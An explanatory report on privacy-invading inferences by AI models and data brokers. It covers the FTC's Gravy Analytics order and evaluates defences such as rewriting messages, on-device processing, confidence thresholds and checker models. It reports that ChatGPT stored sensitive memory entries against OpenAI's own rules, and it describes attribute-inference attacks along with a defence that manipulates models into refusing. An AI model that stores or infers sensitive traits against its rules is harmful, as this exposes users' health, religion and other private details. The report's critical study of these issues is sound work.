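New rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must give notice, explain how the system works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision, so these requirements don't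 cover a shop that uses a guess that a customer is pregnant to choose which coupons to send.

### Gravy Analytics and inferences from location

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024, it used this power against the location data company Gravy Analytics. The FTC accused the company of selling people's locations without consent and of unfairly selling sensitive inferences drawn from those locations. For example, the company allegedly sold lists of people it had identified as attending events related to medical conditions or visiting places of worship.

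Such lists are bound to include mistakes, such as a nurse listed as a patient, but the FTC did not have to prove that any particular inference was false. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Inferring someone's religion can meet this test whether or not the inference is correct.

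The final order, issued in January 2025, bars Gravy Analytics from selling or using sensitive location data, with narrow exceptions for national security and law enforcement. It also requires the company to delete its historic location data and any products derived from them, such as lists of churchgoers, unless it obtains consent or makes the data unidentifiable.

One commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, supported the part of the case about consent but dissented from the part about inferences. He argued that the law does not restrict what conclusions a company may draw from data it has obtained lawfully. On his view, an app with proper permission to track a woman's phone would not break this law by inferring from her clinic visits that she is pregnant, even if she never imagined that use. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month.

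## Ways of limiting inference and what tests of them show

Users can withhold records, designers can restrict what a model looks for, and companies can control what their systems store and mention. These measures need to address both false inferences and true ones that the person doesn't want anyone to make. Both kinds made some participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* uncomfortable.

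### Withholding records

The simplest measure is to give an app or assistant less to read. For example, someone who uses Google's Personal Intelligence can connect a calendar and leave out a photo library. How much this protects people is largely untested. The PRIVA-SEE phone study gave its models contacts, calendar, location and photos together, so it can't show how much less they would have inferred if one of these had been left out.

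The benefit of withholding records probably depends on how many of them contain the same information. Berke and colleagues could predict customers' gender well from a random 15% of product categories, so a customer who hid most of her purchases would still reveal her gender. A medical appointment that appears only in a calendar is easier to protect, because refusing access to the calendar hides the only record of it.

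### Processing records on the device

A model that runs on the user's phone or laptop doesn't have to send records to a company, but the strongest models are too large for such devices. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Privacy and Utility in LLM-Based Product Recommendations*, therefore split the task between the device and a remote server. A small classifier on the device picked out sensitive purchases, meaning products that point to a health concern or illness. GPT-4o, on the server, recommended products based on the other purchases, while Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model on the device, made recommendations based on the sensitive ones. The user received one combined list of ten recommendations.

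The researchers tested the system on Amazon data, using each person's last 20 products. A list of ten recommendations counted as a hit if any of them came from the same broad category, such as books or electronics, as the next product the person chose.

| Method | Hit rate | Sensitive products sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0.626 | 100% |
| Withhold products flagged as sensitive, use both models | 0.606 | 22% |
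| Withhold products flagged as sensitive, use only the server | 0.596 | 22% |
| Withhold all health and beauty products, use both models | 0.526 | 0% |
| Use only the model on the device | 0.467 | 0% |

Withholding the flagged products hardly lowered the hit rate, and the local model recovered only one percentage point of the loss. The first three rates match 62, 60 and 59 hits out of 99, which suggests the test involved only about a hundred people. If so, the differences between these rates are too small to interpret.

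The sensitive products that reached the server were mostly the less revealing ones. On GPT-4o's sensitivity scale of 0 to 1, they averaged 0.20, compared with 0.54 for all sensitive products. But GPT-4o also supplied the labels for training the classifier, so the test measures how closely the classifier matches GPT-4o's labels. The 0% for withholding all health and beauty products is true only by definition. The researchers treated books as non-sensitive, so a book about living with cancer would still go to the server.

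Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted the products that reached the server, but did not ask a model to infer illnesses from them. They acknowledge that the classifier judges each product separately, so a customer who buys ordinary painkillers in large quantities could still reveal chronic pain. Their definition covers only health, so the server would still receive records of buying moving boxes and a single bed.

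Local processing restricts who can make an inference, but whoever controls the computer can still make one. The Japanese bank in the study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues runs its language model on its own premises, and individual transactions never leave the bank, but the bank still uses the resulting profiles for marketing.

### Rewriting messages

People who use a remote model can reword their messages to reveal less. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user about sensitive details and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

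The paper reports that over 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the content to the user. The test was small and lenient. The researchers took about 36 messages that had led to memory entries and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewrite attributed less to the user's personal actions. It chose the rewrite in 94.4% of cases for one version of the tool and in every case for another. Two of the researchers also preferred nearly all the rewrites.

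A rewrite can win this comparison and still reveal a lot. The researchers sent the rewrites to ChatGPT, compared its answers, and judged that 87% to 91% preserved the usefulness of the original. They did not check what ChatGPT would have saved to memory. Impersonal wording may not prevent it from saving personal information, since "Give me bands like Nirvana" led ChatGPT to save "User likes Nirvana."

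A stricter test runs the same inference on the original and the rewritten text, as *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) does. Wang and colleagues also had 240 participants rewrite short invented comments to hide an attribute, then checked whether a model could still infer it. The participants prevented the inference in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT, given the same information, prevented it in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from prompts, prevented it in 24% when it replaced details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general.

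The study used only 32 different comments. Rescriber's percentages exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to remove. Counting these as failures lowers its results to about 19% and 9%. Rescriber's designers built it to remove explicit personal details, which is an easier task than this one.

The researchers told participants which attribute each comment revealed, which is help that ordinary users don't have. Before being told, participants had recognised the attribute in about half of the cases. If noticing a clue and removing it are independent skills, people would block only about 13% of these inferences on their own.

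Rewrites hid personal details when they removed the clue itself. One comment read "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" Replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree" hid the writer's level of education, but deleting "career-wise" did not. In another comment, ChatGPT changed the name of a Munich palace to "a famous palace" but kept the references to a ghostly monarch and ornate halls, and the model could still identify the city from them. A participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

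Wang and colleagues classified the strategies in 124 rewrites, some of which combined several.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting details | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These success rates overstate the rates for all the rewrites, because the researchers aimed to sample equal numbers of successes and failures. If exactly half of the sample succeeded, the true rates would be closer to 18% for paraphrasing and 49% for ambiguity. The ambiguity figure is based on only about 14 rewrites.

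Some inferences survive rewriting because the model guesses from very little evidence. Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member" in a comment about holiday photos, and the model still inferred that the writer was married. Its explanation was that people with families are often of an age at which marriage is common. Rewriting can't reliably block a guess that relies on the base rate, because the model may make the same guess without any text.

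A user who asks a remote model to rewrite a message must send it the original. *GRASP* (2026) addresses this by training a small local model to rewrite the text, try to infer private attributes from the result, and judge whether it keeps the original meaning.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5% on open models, a much larger effect than ordinary rewriting achieved. The method edits the clues and searches for changes to the text that lead a model to refuse. Another version steers models that are unlikely to refuse towards the wrong attribute. The result applies to open models on which the researchers could run this search, so it doesn't show that the same text would be safe from every commercial assistant.

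### Privacy instructions for shopping agents

When an AI agent writes a shopper's messages to a seller, the shopper can tell it what to keep secret. Alavi and Nozari argue that such instructions can't protect information the agent reveals through its overall behavior. For example, an agent representing a student with little money can avoid stating the budget, but the budget still affects which features it asks about and how it reacts to prices throughout the conversation. The seller can infer the budget from this pattern even if no single sentence discloses it, and can infer more when the agent represents its customer more faithfully.

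In Alavi and Nozari's simulated headphone sales, removing personal details from the finished transcripts hardly weakened the seller's estimates of each customer's assigned maximum price. They also removed all financial language from the customer descriptions before the agent saw them, but kept facts such as job, home and hobbies. The estimates still rose by 85 cents for every extra dollar of the assigned maximum, compared with $1.00 for the original descriptions. For the graduate student, whose assigned maximum was $50, the average estimate rose from $88 to $142. The seller knew less about the student and might therefore have asked for a higher price.

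The evidence doesn't fully support the argument. The agents with descriptions were never told to hide what those descriptions implied, so the experiment doesn't show that such an instruction would fail. An agent told to ask every customer the same questions and never comment on prices might reveal much less, though it would also be less useful.

Alavi and Nozari propose three changes to how agents work. An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic request, the agent could present a different description in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person. They expect each change to give up some personalisation for privacy, but haven't tested any of them.

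### Excluded attributes and "unknown"

Once a model has someone's records, designers can still limit what it infers from them. For ethical reasons, Mitsuhashi and colleagues left sexual orientation out of the fixed lists of attributes in their profiling system. Leaving an attribute out is safer than inferring it and hiding the result, because the system then has no field containing that inference, which a company could misuse or a thief could steal.

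However, the model's open-ended descriptions of someone's relationships or social life could suggest the excluded attribute without naming it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also dropped the survey question about sexual orientation from their evaluation, so they did not measure whether the profiles still reveal it. Checking this would require a researcher to try to infer the attribute from the profiles, perhaps in a closed test that discards the individual results.

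The "unknown" option on the fixed lists lets the model abstain when the evidence is too weak, but abstaining reduces coverage. At the bank, excluding payments that involved ambiguous company names cut coverage from about 95% of transactions to 82.6%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues don't report how many wrong inferences this prevented.

Giving a model the option to answer "unknown" doesn't ensure that it will. In simulated conversations by Kaneko and colleagues, models rarely answered "undetermined", although many of their other answers were wrong. Even when a model abstains, its free description can still make the inference, as happened with the personal-development workbook in tests by Mitsuhashi and colleagues.

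### Confidence thresholds

With a threshold, the system uses an inference only if its score is high enough, and otherwise abstains. Mitsuhashi and colleagues recommend a high threshold for targeting advertisements and a lower one for exploring possible audiences.

Suppose a model reads the records of 1,000 households, 220 of which are about to move, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It gives 50 households a 90% chance of moving, 100 a 60% chance, 150 a 30% chance and 700 a 10% chance. The table shows what happens if it predicts a move for every household whose probability is at or above a given threshold.

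| Threshold | Households named | Really moving | Not moving | Movers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 175 |
| 60% | 150 | 105 | 45 | 115 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 150 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 220 | 780 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 60% finds another 60 movers and adds 40 false claims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences. If a true claim brings a benefit *b*, a false one does harm *c*, and the claim has probability *p* of being true, making it is worthwhile on average only if

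*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold should be 50%, and the model should name the top 150 households. If a false claim does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%, and the model should name only the top 50.

Real scores are less reliable than this. If only 60% of the claims scored at 90% were true, the strictest threshold in the table would produce 20 false claims instead of five. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' pregnancy scores clustered near the top of the scale, so a threshold would do little to separate pregnant customers from the rest. Before relying on a threshold, a company would have to compare the scores with known outcomes, and it would have to repeat the comparison when its customers or model changed.

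A threshold also doesn't protect people who want to keep the truth private. If a household is keeping its move secret, a true claim about the move does harm, so *b* is negative and no value of *p* makes the claim worthwhile. Raising the threshold leaves only the claims most likely to expose the secret.

### Labels and expiry dates

A stored inference can cause trouble long after the conversation that produced it. Sun and colleagues recommend that assistants label everything they store about a user with its source. The label would show whether the user stated the information, the assistant inferred it from evidence (with a link to that evidence), or the assistant generated it without evidence. Assistants would treat any inference without a link as a hypothesis.

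They did not test this, and it could fail. The model may assign the wrong label, since self-audits detect unsupported claims imperfectly, or it may ignore a correct label when it writes its next answer. A statement correctly labelled "stated by the user" may also not be about the user, who may have pasted in a job advertisement or written "I" while asking about a parent's illness. A useful label would also record the task for which the user supplied the information.

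*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* provides some evidence that linking inferences to their sources helps people check them. The study's software extracted facts from each participant's messages, generated inferences from those facts, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants used the links to tell whether the system had misread a message's context or invented something, and to decide what to correct or restrict. The study did not compare them with people who had no links.

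An expiry date limits how long an inference can affect later answers. Some participants wanted facts from a task to disappear once it was over. Expiry would also help with outdated information, such as the name of a former partner. But if the original messages or receipts remain, the system can make the same inference again. Corrections would need to last longer than the inferences they correct, or old mistakes would return.

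### Checking by a second model

Sun and colleagues also recommend checking a model's claims with something other than that model. They used a second model only to measure over-inference, but their results allow a rough estimate of how well it would work as a filter.

If an assistant deleted every claim that this model flagged as unsupported, about 58% of the original claims would remain. Going by the judgments of the human annotator who checked the model's labels, about 8% of those remaining would be unsupported, down from about 46% before filtering. This estimate assumes that the annotator is right and that the checker sees the same few facts as the model that made the claims. It would be less reliable for a long purchase history, where a checker might miss the one relevant return.

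A filter could remove over-inferences and keep reasonable inferences, which make up about a third of all claims by Sun and colleagues' own classification. They nevertheless argue that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, because three quarters of the claims go beyond what the user said. The filter would remove most of the claims in a description of someone's home, but less than half of those in a gift suggestion.

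A checker tests whether the records support an inference, not whether the inference is true, so it would delete a correct guess that lacked support and keep a wrong inference that had it. It would also keep "she may be pregnant" if the customer's purchases supported it, even if she wanted to keep the pregnancy private.

### Asking users and giving them control

Users are in the best position to correct mistakes about themselves. The 18 participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* described and sketched the controls they wanted over inferences from their ChatGPT histories. Some wanted to correct or remove errors. One wanted to reply to an inference and tell the chatbot it was wrong, because she had asked about the subject only once. Others accepted that an inference was accurate but wanted to restrict its use. The researchers used these responses to propose different controls for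 three stages.

| Stage | Main concern | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Making an inference | A single task becomes a lasting claim about the user | Show the evidence and let the user accept or reject the inference |
| Storing it | The inference is wrong, private or outdated | Correct or delete it, restrict its use, or let it expire |
| Passing it on | An advertiser or another tool uses it for a different purpose | Ask for approval for each recipient and purpose |

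Many participants distinguished personal from professional matters. One divided the sketch into three zones: the user's personal life, which nobody should have access to; everyday tasks, which the company could see but not use for personalisation; and professional goals and interests, which it could use to personalise answers. Participants generally guarded inferences about relationships most, but even on these their views varied too much for one rule to suit everyone.

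The researchers did not build these controls, so it isn't clear how many people would use them. Approving every inference could take a lot of time, and users who had to review the 100 or more attributes that GPT-5.5 stored in the memory pilot by Sun and colleagues would probably start approving them without reading them. Permission settings for whole categories take less effort, but they can't distinguish a harmless remark about a sister from one about her pregnancy.

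Asking the user to confirm an inference can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. If an assistant asks "Are you pregnant?" on a shared tablet, it reveals its suspicion before the user can reject it. It should ask only for what the task requires, such as whether a traveller has any medical restrictions. Other people mentioned in the user's records, such as a sister-in-law in a calendar, would never see the question and so could not correct the inference.

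### Company rules and measured behaviour

Companies also set rules for what their assistants should store or mention. Venkatachary writes that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as a user's health, though it will discuss such data if asked. This would rule out a holiday recommendation that begins with an unprompted reference to a pregnancy. Google's account includes no measurement of how often Gemini meets this aim. The aim also covers only assumptions, so it doesn't stop Gemini from retrieving an email about a clinic when the user asks for something else.

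Dash and colleagues describe OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's memory, using OpenAI's help page from January 2026 and a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions. Under these rules, ChatGPT should store useful information, such as preferences and recurring tasks, but not sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user explicitly asks.

The researchers' analysis suggests that ChatGPT often broke this rule. About 144 memory entries contained special category data, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Even if all 84 explicit requests the researchers found had concerned sensitive details, about 60 sensitive entries would have had no request behind them.

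That count is uncertain because the search for requests and GPT-4o's sorting of the entries were rough. Some entries may also predate the wording of the rules. But a single entry such as "User has rheumatoid arthritis" can matter to the person it describes, and an error rate that looks low across all entries can still affect many users.

The evidence better fits another of OpenAI's rules, that ChatGPT is supposed to favour lasting information over short-lived details. Among the entries with psychological content, desires and intentions were far more common than emotions and perceptions. That makes memory more useful for later conversations, but a user may find a lasting record of her hopes more intrusive than a note about one afternoon's mood.

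### Where the aims conflict

The measures differ in how they affect false inferences and true but unwelcome ones.

| Measure | False inferences | True but unwelcome inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding records | May reduce or increase them | Prevents them if no other record gives the same clue |
| Processing on the device | Little direct effect | Keeps some of them from outside companies |
| Rewriting messages | Depends on the method | Prevents some, but often fails |
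| Excluding an attribute | Prevents direct claims about it | Prevents direct claims, but not indirect ones |
| "Unknown" and thresholds | Reduce them if the scores are informative | Remove only the uncertain ones |
| Provenance labels and second models | Should reduce unsupported claims | Little effect unless users can restrict access |
| Expiry | Removes outdated claims | Limits how long they remain in use |
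| Correction by the user | Removes errors that the user notices | No effect without a separate way to restrict them |
| Rules against unprompted mentions | Prevent some from reaching the user or others nearby | Same effect, but the inference may remain in storage |

Protecting privacy and preventing wrong inferences can conflict. An assistant that sees an order for nappies but not the message explaining that they are for a friend is more likely to infer that the buyer has a new baby. Access to the messages could correct the mistake but would also expose the friend's conversation. A customer might also have to reveal a fertility problem to convince an assistant that she isn't pregnant.

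Misdirection replaces a true inference with a false one. Someone who posts anonymously may be happy for a model to place them in the wrong city, because the error protects them and nobody acts on it. But misdirection in records that a bank or benefits office reads could lead to a refused loan or a stopped payment.

The safeguards can also conflict with each other. A provenance label needs a link to the original message, so the system has to keep private evidence that an expiry date would delete. Processing that evidence on the device keeps it private, but a second model on a remote server can check a claim only if it receives the evidence. A company could run a smaller checker on the device instead, but it might miss more mistakes.

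Refusing to discuss a subject can itself reveal information. In the study by Kaneko and colleagues, the model seemed to treat a simulated user's refusal to discuss insurance as a sign that the user had none. An assistant that became vague about pregnancy only after finding evidence that a user was pregnant would give a similar clue to anyone watching the screen. To avoid this, it would have to treat the subject the same way for every user, whether or not it had found such evidence.
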